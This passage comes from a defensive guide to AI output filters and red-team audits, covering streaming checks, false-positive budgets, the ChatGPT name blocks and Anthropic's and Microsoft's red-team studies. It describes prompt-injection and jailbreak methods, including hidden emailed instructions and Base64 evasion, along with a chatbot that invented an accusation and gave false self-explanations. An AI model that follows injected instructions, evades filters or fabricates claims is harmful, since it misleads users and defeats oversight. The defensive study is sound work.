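Regeneration gives the user a complete answer but requires another model call and another check. It works best when the model is shown specifically what to correct. On one collection in Zhang and colleagues' test, 16.8 per cent of answers contained a quotation over 50 characters after a general instruction to rewrite, compared with 10.9 per cent when the rewriting model was shown the copied passages. Refusing whenever rewriting failed removed the remaining long quotations, but lowered the answers' average relevance from 2.9 to 2.6 on a five-point scale.

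Letting the model retry after the filter blocks an answer is risky when the request is harmful. Suppose the model writes a harmful answer on every attempt, and the filter catches 60 per cent of them. If the service stops after the first attempt, the user has a 40 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer. If it allows two retries, and the filter's misses are independent, the chance rises to 78 per cent. Retries are therefore reasonable when the model has accidentally copied text or included a stray phone number, but not when a request keeps producing the same kind of harm.

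Human review suits uncertain cases, but only if there are few of them. In the test by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, one version of their system sent 68.5 per cent of all texts to a person. Most of the 5,000 test texts were attacks, so everyday traffic would produce a smaller share, but no service could have people review anything close to 68.5 per cent. Another version used a small language model to recheck about a third of the texts, at 2.5 seconds each, and the model changed 1,492 referrals to blocks. A person takes much longer, so a chat user will receive either a fixed reply or an unreviewed answer in the meantime.

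A filter can also record a match and deliver the answer anyway. The program agentgateway, which passes traffic between applications and models, has an "audit" setting for this as well as the usual "reject". Microsoft's service likewise returns separate fields for whether it detected a problem and whether it filtered the text. Recording without blocking is a good way to test a new word rule, since staff can see what it would have blocked before any user loses an answer.

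### Answers that arrive word by word

A streamed answer forces a choice between delay and exposure. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for adding checks to a language model, makes the choice explicit. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* lists these settings:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `enabled` | False | Must be True before the toolkit can stream answers that have output checks |
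| `chunk_size` | 200 tokens | How much new text the program collects before each check |
| `context_size` | 50 tokens | How much of the previous chunk the next check reads again |
| `stream_first` | True | Sends each chunk to the user before checking it; False checks first |

With the default order, the user may already have read up to 200 tokens of a harmful answer when the program stops it with an error message. That is acceptable if the answer has only drifted off topic, but it doesn't protect a leaked password. Checking each chunk before showing it avoids this problem but delays the first words. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, collecting 200 takes four seconds, and collecting the 300 in NVIDIA's example of a cautious configuration takes six. Chunks of 50 tokens cut the wait to one second but require four times as many checks as chunks of 200.

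AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same choice for Bedrock, Amazon's cloud model service. By default, Bedrock checks text before sending it. The faster mode sends each piece immediately and blocks only what follows a violation. It doesn't support masking, because the program can't mask text it has already sent. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks. That is about 12 tokens of English, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would need about 80 checks. With a word list, these checks take a few hundredths of a second in total. The faster of the two guard models compared earlier needs 68 milliseconds per call, so it would add more than five seconds over the whole answer.

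Chunks overlap so that the filter can recognise a match that crosses a boundary. With 50 tokens of context, it receives any match of up to 51 tokens whole. But even when the program checks each chunk before delivering it, the user already has those 50 tokens from the previous chunk. If a card number begins at the end of one chunk, the user gets its first digits before the filter checks the rest. NVIDIA writes that the user never sees blocked content in this mode, which is true of the new chunk but not of the beginning of a match in the previous one.

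To close this gap, the program can hold back the last part of each chunk until it has checked the next one. For a word list, this part can be short. If the longest entry has 40 characters, the program never needs to hold back more than that, which is about ten tokens, or a fifth of a second at the speed above. The Aho-Corasick search gives an even tighter limit, because its position in the tree shows how many of the latest characters could still begin a listed term. A developer can therefore run the word list on nearly every token with almost no delay, and reserve the large chunks for classifiers and quotation checks.

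### When the filter fails

A filter can crash, run out of time or lose its connection to the service that hosts it. The developer has to decide beforehand whether answers then go out unchecked (failing open) or are withheld (failing closed). The assistant that gives a million answers a day has a filter that catches 60 of the 100 harmful ones. During a one-hour outage, failing open would let two or three more harmful answers through, while failing closed would withhold about 42,000 answers.

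For mild insults, failing open is clearly better. For a rule against text that sexualises children, most developers would accept the outage. They can reduce the conflict by running the most important word rules on the same machine as the application, where they keep working if a remote classifier goes down. Time-outs on a single answer are different and should count as a match, because a user may be able to cause them. If the program skips the check when a pattern runs slowly, anyone who finds text that slows it can get around the filter.

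The application also has to detect a filter failure. Microsoft's *Azure.AI.OpenAI Namespace*, a programming reference, lists one type for errors in an answer's filter result and another for blocklist matches. Code that checks only for matches could treat an error as a clean result.

Some failures produce no error. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found in their own system's records that its blocking threshold had worked only during the first 48 requests. In the version without the second look, every later block came from a component meant for outputs, which the system had mistakenly run on a copy of the input. That component also caused all 23 blocks of harmless requests. The totals alone looked plausible. A simple safeguard is to send the filter a harmless test phrase from its own blocklist every few minutes and raise an alarm if the phrase passes.

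The researchers could reconstruct this only because they had kept a record of each decision. The log entry for a match should contain the rule and its version, the component that applied the rule, the form of the text in which it matched, the action taken and how long the check took. For a streamed answer, it should also show how much the user had already received. The program should log skipped and failed checks separately from clean ones. It should also count the answers that passed, because the number of blocks is hard to interpret without a total. It shouldn't copy a matched password or card number into the log, which more people may be able to read than the original answer. A masked version with the last few digits is usually enough to investigate a complaint.

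## Measuring what the filter catches and what it blocks by mistake

A filter's log shows how many answers it flagged, but someone has to judge which of those flags were right. Suppose reviewers could read all of the assistant's million answers from one day and label each as harmful or harmless. Their labels would divide the answers into four groups:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
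| Flagged | 60 | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| Delivered | 40 | 998,900 | 998,940 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful answers that the filter flags, here 60 of 100, or 60 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags, 1,000 of 999,900, or 0.1 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, 60 of 1,060, or about 6 per cent.

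So a filter that flags only one harmless answer in a thousand is still wrong 94 times out of 100 when it flags something. Harmless answers outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, and even a tiny share of them is a large number. If r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate (the share of all answers that are harmful), then

precision = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

When harm is rare, precision depends far more on f than on r. If the filter caught all 100 harmful answers and still flagged 1,000 harmless ones, precision would rise only to 9 per cent. If it still caught 60 but flagged only 100 harmless ones, precision would be 37.5 per cent. A team that wants more reliable flags should therefore fix the rules that flag harmless answers before adding new terms.

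A filter with low precision can still be worth using if the harm it prevents is serious enough. This filter blocks about 17 harmless answers for every harmful one it stops. Most people would accept that to block instructions for making a nerve agent, but not to block swearing.

### Test sets full of attacks

On a test set with 500 harmful and 500 harmless answers, the same filter flags 300 harmful answers and an average of 0.5 harmless ones, so its precision is 99.8 per cent. Precision is higher only because the base rate of harmful answers is one in two instead of one in 10,000. F1 depends on precision, so it rises too, from 0.10 on the real traffic to 0.75 on the test set. An F1 score such as the one the EGS researchers used to cut down their word list therefore won't hold for a service with a different share of harmful text.

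Recall and the false-positive rate don't have this problem, because recall is measured only on harmful answers and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones. A developer can take both from a published test and put their own base rate into the formula. But if the harmless examples in the test set are unlike the service's everyday answers, the false-positive rate will be wrong, and 500 such examples are too few to measure a rate of one in a thousand.

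Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested their prompt injection detector, CASCADE, on 5,000 inputs, of which 3,479 were attacks. Prompt injection is text that tries to override the instructions a developer has given a model. Run by itself, CASCADE's engine of 93 patterns caught 61.05 per cent of the attacks and flagged 6.05 per cent of the harmless texts. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that were attacks, was 95.85 per cent. If one text in 10,000 were an attack, the same engine would flag about 61 attacks and 60,000 harmless texts in every million, and its precision would fall to 0.1 per cent.

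### What counts as a flag

CASCADE can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. Most measures recognise only two outcomes, so the researchers had to decide whether a referral counts as a flag. For the version that combines rules with a comparison to known examples, and makes no use of a second language model, they computed the results both ways:

| Counted as a flag | Harmless texts flagged | False-positive rate | Recall |
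|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks and referrals | 178 of 1,521 | 11.70% | 94.77% |
| Blocks only | 23 of 1,521 | 1.51% | 0.80% |

The system never achieved 95 per cent recall and a 1.5 per cent false-positive rate at the same time, though a seller could truthfully advertise both figures by taking one from each row. If referrals are not counted, the system caught almost nothing, because it referred most texts to a person and blocked only 51.

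Whether to count a referral as a block depends on what happens to the user. If a referred answer waits in a queue, a chat user has lost it just as if the filter had blocked it, so the referral should count. If the service delivers the answer and somebody reads it later, the referral takes up only the reviewer's time. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend publishing the number of texts that ended in each state, which lets readers count either way.

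All 23 wrong blocks came from the output component that the system mistakenly ran on its input. Most of the wrongly blocked texts contained a word such as "password" or "token". One asked about resetting a forgotten password, and another asked for advice on creating strong passwords. The test included no model answers, so it didn't measure how the component performs on them. But a useful answer to either question would also contain the word "password", so a developer who puts such a keyword in an output filter should expect the same mistake.

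On its own, the complete system's rule module (not the 93-pattern engine) would have flagged 801 of the 1,521 harmless texts, or 52.66 per cent. The later stages cleared 750 of these and flagged 127 others, which gives the 178 false positives in the table. They also raised recall from 83.53 to 94.77 per cent. On these totals, the rules flag broadly and the later stages mostly remove false positives.

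The totals, however, combine two kinds of text with very different results. About two thirds of the records consist of a text inside a fixed frame that imitates a call to a software tool. The rule module flagged all 747 harmless texts in such a frame but only 54 of the 774 without one, or 7 per cent. The complete system flagged 24 of the framed harmless texts and 154 of the unframed ones. The later stages therefore reduced false positives only among framed texts. Among unframed texts, they nearly tripled the false positives while roughly doubling the share of attacks caught.

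The frames also revealed which texts were attacks. Harmless texts appeared only in a neutral frame, and attacks appeared only in frames that contained attack phrases of their own. A rule that checked only the frame would have caught 72.84 per cent of the attacks with no false positives, a better result than the 93 patterns achieved.

Wrong labels also distorted the measured false-positive rate. The researchers read eight of the harmless texts that the complete system had flagged and the separate rule engine had not. Four were ordinary requests, including one for how to repair a cracked pipe and one for an analogy for the greenhouse effect. One text labelled harmless asked for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, so the flag was correct. Errors like this barely change a rate of 11.70 per cent, but when the true rate is about 0.1 per cent, a few wrong labels in every thousand can outnumber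 the real false positives.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited their own system on the same 5,000 texts they had used to develop it and set its thresholds, so the results are probably better than they would be on new data. However, they reported findings that contradict several of their own earlier statements about the system and released the individual decisions so that others can check them, and few evaluations of filters do both.

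### Order numbers that look like card numbers

*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test of rules applied to outputs. The rules used patterns and listed phrases to check 29 draft replies from an automated email system for personal data and for promises that a company shouldn't make. Precision was 0.733, recall 0.688 and the false-positive rate 0.308, which corresponds to 11 of 16 bad drafts caught and 4 of 13 good ones blocked.

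Every wrongly blocked draft contained a harmless number that looked like a sensitive one. The rules flagged a 16-digit order reference and a 14-digit invoice number as card numbers, and a ticket number as a national insurance number. The missed drafts contained real account details in an unusual format or a promise of reimbursement in words that weren't on the list. Broader patterns would catch more of these drafts but would also block more harmless ones.

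The rates are a poor guide to everyday email. The researchers wrote 11 of the 29 drafts specifically to defeat the rules, and they warn that real traffic could give quite different figures. The kind of mistake does carry over. Order, invoice and ticket numbers fill the replies of any customer-service assistant, so such a service should check them first for false positives.

Checksums reduce false matches but don't eliminate them. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a program that replaces personal data in prompts before they reach a model. To recognise an American bank routing number, which has nine digits, the program multiplies the digits by 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 1, 3, 7 and 1 in turn and checks that the sum is a multiple of 10. The made-up number 123456780 gives 150 and passes, as do about one in ten random nine-digit numbers. If 20,000 of the assistant's daily answers contained some other nine-digit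 number, about 2,000 would still be false matches, twice as many as the whole filter produces in the running example. The paper also says that the Luhn check "eliminates" false positives from serial numbers and tracking codes, which is too strong, because about one in ten of those also passes.

A checksum can also reject a number that the filter should catch. The instructions for labelling personal data in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) count a number as a card number only if the text identifies it as one. A number that someone presents as their credit card gets the label even if it fails the checksum, so a pattern with a checksum would miss it. The same pattern would wrongly flag the standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 when the text calls it an order number, because it passes the checksum.

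The nearby words are better evidence here, and a rule can check them too. It might ignore a number that directly follows "order", "invoice" or "ticket", unless "card" appears in the same sentence. Measured results will also depend on the testers' labelling instructions. If testers were told to label by format alone, the blocked order number would count as a correct flag rather than a mistake.

### Who loses answers

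A false-positive rate is an average over all answers, but the mistakes are rarely spread evenly. Suppose 20,000 of the assistant's million daily answers are about recovering from abuse, and 800 of the filter's 1,000 false positives are among them. The overall rate is 0.1 per cent, but the filter wrongly blocks one in 25 answers about recovering from abuse, compared with about one in 4,900 on other subjects.

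ChatGPT's blocked names are an extreme case. Few answers mention any particular law professor, so the blocks would barely have raised an overall false-positive rate, yet they affected every answer that named one of these people. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. A block could occur even if the user hadn't typed the name. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, whose name was also blocked, noted that ChatGPT broke down on "a question for which my name is the answer", as quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), which he directs.

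Some of these people had been harmed before they were blocked, and Zittrain had never asked for a block. *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024) describes how ChatGPT had accused Turley, a law professor, of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that didn't exist. The later block stopped the chatbot from repeating the accusation, but also from saying anything true about him. Turley asks whether people should have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten, and finds no established precedent in the United States for a right to be known.

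David Mayer, a theatre professor who died in 2023, had trouble for years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the same name as an alias. According to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), his family described disrupted travel and frozen payments. OpenAI wouldn't say whether this had anything to do with ChatGPT's block on the name.

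OpenAI removed the block on "David Mayer" within days of the publicity in late 2024, but the other names stayed blocked longer. The advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked ChatGPT about Turley in April 2025 and still received "I'm unable to produce a response." OpenAI evidently corrects a block faster when many people share the name and it attracts a lot of press than when one person complains.

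AI Dungeon, a text adventure game with stories written by a language model, shows what can happen when a company has no time to test its filter. In 2021 OpenAI, which supplied the model, found that some players were generating sexual stories about children. The game's developer, Latitude, could adopt OpenAI's filters, which would also have blocked ordinary fantasy violence, or quickly build its own. It built its own, and AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* later called the result rushed and "poorly executed".

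Players reported that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning, according to a May 2021 Wired article in the AI Incident Database. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player describes a story about a mother in which the filter wouldn't let the model mention her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. Latitude told Vice that such flags were mistakes. The filter affected what players typed and what the model wrote. The harm it targeted was extremely serious, so few people objected to its aim, but players were angry about losing innocent stories and learning that moderators could read their private ones after a keyword match.

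Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) reports that by August 2021 Latitude and OpenAI had agreed to stop blocking AI Dungeon players whose text triggered OpenAI's filter. Under its current rules, the game doesn't moderate unpublished single-player stories or penalise players for them. It generates several possible responses and filters those, with no human review when the model reaches one of its limits. The company has thus moved its checks from the player's text to the model's output, where a mistaken match removes one possible continuation of the story.

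Other groups lose answers because of how they write or where they live. In April 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Matching whole words prevents that mistake but doesn't help people who use a reclaimed slur about themselves. Such people wrote more than half of the posts that Chance and Chang collected. There is little direct evidence about word lists applied to assistants' answers, and much of it consists of individual complaints. Those complaints will under-represent people who don't know that a filter exists or don't write in a language its staff can read.

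A developer who compares groups also has to separate the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that models giving opinions were more likely to support permissive governments, and to say that people should not protest against restrictive ones. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported that major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. Both findings concern the models' own behaviour, which deleting words from a blocklist wouldn't change.

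Only the filter's log can show which component was responsible for a block. Asking the model doesn't help, because it has no access to a filter that runs after it. The Oversight Board also warns that models give confident explanations of their answers that may be false. When The New York Times asked ChatGPT about the David Mayer block, the chatbot replied that it could normally mention any name.

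### Setting a budget and testing a rule silently

A false-positive budget is a limit on how many harmless answers the filter may block. To set one, the team first needs to know how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Hardening x402* (2026), which tests a filter for personal data in automated payments, calls missed personal data a "false pass" and wrongly flagged text a "false block". A false block only replaces some text attached to a payment, which still goes through, so the paper prefers false blocks to false passes. That reasoning works for masking text, but not for a rule that withholds a whole answer from someone asking about an overdose.

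For each rule, the team can decide how many harmless answers, k, it would accept blocking to stop one harmful answer. The rule then needs a precision (the share of blocked answers that are harmful) of at least 1/(1 + k). The team might set k at 5 for leaked card numbers, which requires a precision of about 17 per cent, and at 1,000 for instructions that could cause mass deaths, which requires about 0.1 per cent.

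The filter as a whole also needs a limit on wrongly blocked answers, because the mistakes of separate rules add up. Forty rules that each wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of answers could together block almost 40,000 of the assistant's answers a day. Suppose the team allows the filter to block 200 harmless answers a day in total, or one in 5,000 answers, and allots 50 of those to a new rule for card numbers.

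The rule then records its matches while the service delivers answers as usual. Two weeks is a reasonable minimum because weekday and weekend traffic differ, and a trial on a homework helper should also cover both term and holidays. In this example the rule matches 150 answers a day, or 2,100 over the two weeks. Reviewers read a random 300 of them and find 30 real card numbers and 270 harmless numbers. Precision is 10 per cent and the rule would wrongly block about 135 answers a day, so it fails both tests.

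Of the 270 harmless matches, 200 are order or invoice numbers, so the team adds an exception based on the preceding word. If the exception removes those 200 and no real card numbers, precision rises to 30 per cent and the expected number of harmless blocks falls to 35 a day. The revised rule then meets both limits on the sample the team used to write it. The exception may work less well on new traffic, so the rule should run silently for another few days to test it.

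During the silent period, the rule lets through about 15 real card numbers a day that it could have blocked, or 210 over two weeks. The team can avoid much of the delay by running the rule on stored answers from the previous month, if its privacy policy allows that. It can also start blocking at once with a narrow version, such as numbers directly after the words "card number", while the broad version runs silently. Reviewers should see the words around a match with the digits masked, and users should know that staff may read samples, which AI Dungeon's players learned only after it had happened.

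This test measures the rule's precision and how many harmless answers it blocks, but it can't measure recall because reviewers see only the answers the rule matched. In the running example, 40 harmful answers are among the 998,940 the filter let through, so reviewers would have to read about 25,000 random answers, on average, to find one. Measuring recall requires a set of known harmful answers, which a red-team audit can supply.

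Before the rule goes live, the team should break down its false positives by language, topic and part of the service. A rule can stay within its limit of 50 false positives a day even if all 50 fall in one small group of answers. In that case the team can narrow the rule for those answers, or have it flag them for review instead of blocking them.

The rule can then start blocking for a small share of users, perhaps 5 per cent, before it applies to everyone. Measurement has to continue because traffic changes. For example, a news story about someone who shares a blocked name can multiply false positives overnight. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) describes a suitable design for a system that checks generated documents. The system returns the checked document first, then sends the results and the version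 of the settings to a queue. A background program computes the totals and proposes changes, so the measurements don't delay the user.

A person should approve any proposal that makes a rule broader. If a rule against a mild harm blocks more than twice as many answers in a day as the silent test predicted, the program can automatically return it to silent mode and alert the rule's owner. For a rule against a serious harm, the program should send the alert but keep blocking, since the extra matches may be a real attack.

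## Planning and running the red-team audit

A red-team audit can supply the harmful answers needed to measure recall. The planning team first has to decide what it wants to learn, whom the testers should imitate, what they should try and who will judge the answers. It should write these decisions down before the first attempt, because it is easy to redefine success after seeing the answers.

### The question and the attacker

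An audit can search for unknown problems or measure a known one, and the same attempts rarely do both well. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists planning questions that distinguish audits meant to survey many weaknesses from audits of one specific risk. For the assistant with a million daily answers, a specific question might be whether a user can get a private person's phone number past the filter. The team can answer that by running a fixed set of prompts and counting how many succeed. "How could this assistant harm a pupil?" is a broad question, better answered with a list of examples than with a percentage.

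The team should also decide which results would change its plans. For instance, it might agree to postpone a launch if more than two of 100 attempts get a complete card number past the filter.

A threat model describes who might cause harm, with what skill and what access. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sets out the one that Microsoft's red team uses. It records the system, the actor the testers imitate, the actor's methods, the weakness those methods exploit, and the impact. In one example, a scammer emails hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant summarises their mail. The assistant follows the instructions as if they came from its user and displays a malicious link. Testers who imitated only hostile users would miss this attack, because the user is the victim.

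Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the impact, the last step in this chain, and working backwards. The actor does not have to be hostile. The team has played users who were grieving or talked of harming themselves, and they think a harmful answer is probably worse when it reaches someone who never tried to get it. For such users, testers should record both the supportive messages the filter blocks and the dangerous advice it lets through.

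The attacker's skill and access, along with the model's own abilities, determine which methods are worth trying. Much research uses gradients, calculations inside the model that show how to change a prompt to get a particular output. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that simple hand-written attacks, which don't require access to the model's internals, often work just as well. A small model that can't decode Base64 won't follow instructions written in it. When testing an output filter, the testers should check whether the model can write Base64 that decodes to readable text, since the filter checks only the answer.

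### Testing the product that people use

Developers often offer one model through a website, an app and an API, with different safeguards on each. For example, someone who tested ChatGPT's blocked names only through OpenAI's API would have found no filter.

A test of election answers from chatbots and search tools led to a dispute in 2026. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on 151,872 answers from seven of these tools, to questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and for Claude the share was one in three. This was mostly a test of ordinary questions rather than a red-team audit, and it examined complete answers rather than a filter.

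McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covered the problem for NPR in November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic responded that the testers had done part of their research through the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The testers said they had compared Claude's answers from the interface and the web and found them similar.

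Both statements can be true. The comparison makes it less likely that the interface caused the high error rate, but the comparison was internal, and similar error rates wouldn't show that the same safeguards were active. Anthropic had also recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website for requests about whom to vote for, so at least one safeguard could differ between the two versions. To settle such a dispute, testers can send 200 randomly chosen prompts from their set to both versions on the same day, several times each, and have graders judge the answers without knowing which version produced them. A difference between the versions matters only if it is larger than the usual difference between two runs of the same version.

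The length of the conversation also affects the result. In NPR's own test, all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but after two or three prompts, four of them listed candidates who fitted the user's stated views. Testers who stopped at the first reply would have passed all five. OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Both points apply to nearly every red-team attempt. Anthropic said that about 0.01 per cent of Claude's US conversations in one September week included requests for advice on whom or what to vote for.

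### A grid of harms, languages and uses

The team can plan its coverage with a grid of harms, languages and uses. For example, eight harms, five languages and three uses of the assistant (homework, translation and general chat) make 120 cells, and ten attempts per cell make 1,200 attempts. At ten attempts an hour, the testing takes 120 hours, and each further language adds 24 hours. The team can try the most serious harms 30 times per cell and skip minor ones, provided it lists the untested cells in its report. Feffer and colleagues ask for such a list so that readers can tell whether an audit covered their own use.

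Results in one language are weak evidence about another. Microsoft's red team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Although the models' later training, including safety training, had used only English, their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well. An English word list doesn't carry over in this way, so an assistant could pass an audit in Dutch because the model refuses, while the filter contributes nothing. Users can also go without help more often in one language than in another. In the election test, 32 per cent of Spanish voting questions ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

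Published attack sets are a poor basis for choosing which harms to test. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers and found that 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone agrees on, such as leaks of private information or training data. Rules are relatively good at catching leaks, so a team that copies its prompts from the literature will probably test too little for the harms its filter catches best.

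A grid also contains only the harms its designers thought of. The team might reserve a fifth of the time for testers to follow their own ideas, and add a row for any new harm they find.

### Anthropic's crowdworker study

At Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues ran one of the first large red-team audits, reported in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Its models are long out of date, but few later studies describe their methods in as much detail. The researchers paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to an assistant and try to make it "behave badly". At each turn, the assistant offered two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to find a failure and gave the researchers data for training a harmfulness scorer. Afterwards, workers rated their success from 0 to 4, without knowing which of four types of model they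 had attacked.

The study collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters:

| Type of model | Safeguard | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None; one sample conversation shows the model how to act as an assistant | 5,152 | No clear change with size |
| Prompted | 14 sample conversations show a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 | Little or no harder to attack than the plain model |
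| Rejection sampling | The model writes 16 replies and the trained scorer keeps the two least harmful | 3,981 | Hardest to attack overall, though often because its replies were evasive |
| Reinforcement learning | Training rewards the model for replies that the scorer rates highly | 7,871 | Harder to attack as size increased, according to the scorer |

Rejection sampling checks the model's outputs, but it uses a trained scorer, so its success is not evidence that word lists work. The study also measured harmfulness with that scorer, which favours rejection sampling and the models trained by reinforcement learning, because both were built to score well on it. The workers' own ratings are a useful second measure. Rejection sampling also did best on those ratings, but larger models trained by reinforcement learning did not do clearly better than smaller ones.

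The 14 sample conversations barely helped the prompted model against people who could adapt their questions. This surprised the researchers, because the conversations had made models less toxic in their earlier work with fixed test prompts.

Workers reported success in about 35 per cent of attacks across all models, but this average is weighted towards the largest prompted model, which received 46 per cent of the attacks. About 50 workers produced about 80 per cent of the attacks, and some reused a template, asking for an insult and changing only the target group and the first letter. The main results held after the researchers adjusted for differences between workers, but the attacks are much less varied than you would expect from their number. None asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained on Python programs. Anthropic staff also found a type of role-play attack that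 worked but is missing from the collection.

### Experts, crowdworkers and automated attackers

The crowdworkers' pay came to at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold, to $15 or more per attack. Nobody can calculate the cost per attack for experts, because companies haven't published what they spend on them. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, five by AI companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON, and none of the organizers disclosed the full cost.

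| Testers | What they find best | What they tend to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Dangerous detail in fields such as medicine or weapons; attacks that combine several weaknesses | Harms outside their field | Specialists' time, sometimes over months |
| Crowdworkers | Offensive or unethical answers to many different wordings | Harms that take specialist knowledge or long preparation | Pay, plus the engineering to run the study |
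| Automated attackers | Variations on a known attack, and how often it works | Harms that their grader can't recognise | Computing, and people to check the results |

Time limits explain part of the difference between experts and crowdworkers. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and concentrated on harms that were easy to produce. Two companies reported testing for six or seven months before release. None of the six exercises gave crowdworkers both open-ended instructions and plenty of time, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to expertise. A team can reduce the problem by setting both a minimum and a maximum time for each cell of the grid.

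Microsoft automates much of the work with PyRIT, an open-source toolkit. The toolkit supplies sets of prompts, converts them into other forms, runs attacks that adapt to the target's replies, and scores the answers. Automation also makes it easy to repeat prompts, which matters because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. In a test for gender bias, Microsoft's team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

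A sensible audit of the assistant would begin with a few days of expert testing, include people who know the service's users, and then automate variations on the attacks that worked. An automated attacker that starts from successful attacks will neglect cells where nothing has worked yet, so paid testers can spend the remaining time on those.

### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish this work sharply from benchmarking. Benchmarking involves giving several models the same prompts to compare their results, and it measures harms that are already defined. Red teaming starts with one product and its users and can uncover harms that no benchmark includes. In one operation, the team connected a jailbroken model to speech software to see whether it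 could run a phone scam from start to finish. Findings like this can later become a benchmark.

A team that keeps a regression set can easily confuse a benchmark with an audit. Rerunning old failures is a benchmark. It shows whether those failures have come back, but a filter can pass every item and still miss a new kind of attack. A team that replaces its audits with reruns will see its results improve without learning whether the service is safer.

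Bullwinkel and colleagues warn against testing only the model. In a video application, they found an outdated component that an attacker could have used to reach internal systems, a familiar security flaw unrelated to the model's output. A rule filter is software too, so its audit should cover slow-running patterns, failed connections to the filter, and access to its logs.

Red-teaming will probably never be finished. The practical goal is to use repeated rounds of testing and repair to make an attack take more time or money than it is worth to the attacker. Microsoft used such rounds on its Phi-3 models.

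### Grading the answers

The same set of answers can look safe or unsafe depending on the grader. In *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex*, Maiorano (2026) tried to measure how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refuses attacks on its own. Maiorano switched off the nine regular expressions that the test system normally used to check prompts and left everything else unchanged, which is a good way to find out what each layer contributes. One grader searched the answers for refusal phrases and found no blocked attacks in 1,430 trials. A second grader, itself a Gemini model, classed 56 to 100 per cent of attacks as blocked, depending on the category.

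But the two graders judged answers to different prompts. The phrase-matching grader covered the 45 original prompts and paraphrases of them, while the model grader covered versions that an attacking model had rewritten over several rounds. The rewritten prompts may have been easier to recognise as attacks, so the target may really have refused them more often. Maiorano's conclusion that phrase matching missed refusals is plausible, but it's impossible to tell from the figures how much of the gap comes from the graders and how much from the prompts. Having both graders judge every answer would separate the two effects.

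The model grader's figures also rest on only 125 evaluations, and one of the two 100 per cent results rests on just five. The grader came from the same model family as the target, so it may have counted too many responses as refusals.

A grader that finds no refusals in 1,430 trials needs checking. Maiorano confirmed that the grader reported no blocks on a dummy system without defences, but a grader that cannot detect blocks would give the same result. The team should also test every grader on some answers that people have already identified as refusals and some that are plainly harmful.

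People disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers reread 1,000 red-team conversations and compared their ratings with the attacker's. Agreement beyond chance was 0.32 out of a possible 1 on the five-point scale, 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure, and 0.55 when they also excluded the attacker's rating. They had deliberately left "harmful" undefined. A written harm policy with examples on both sides of the line should improve agreement, though they didn't test that.

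Two people could independently grade a random 200 of the assistant's 1,200 attempts and settle their disagreements by checking the policy. The team can then compare an automated grader with those labels before using it on the other 1,000. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that model graders work well for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so specialists should grade answers in those fields. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's study could get instructions for making a bomb without knowing whether they would work.

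### Severity, records and care for testers

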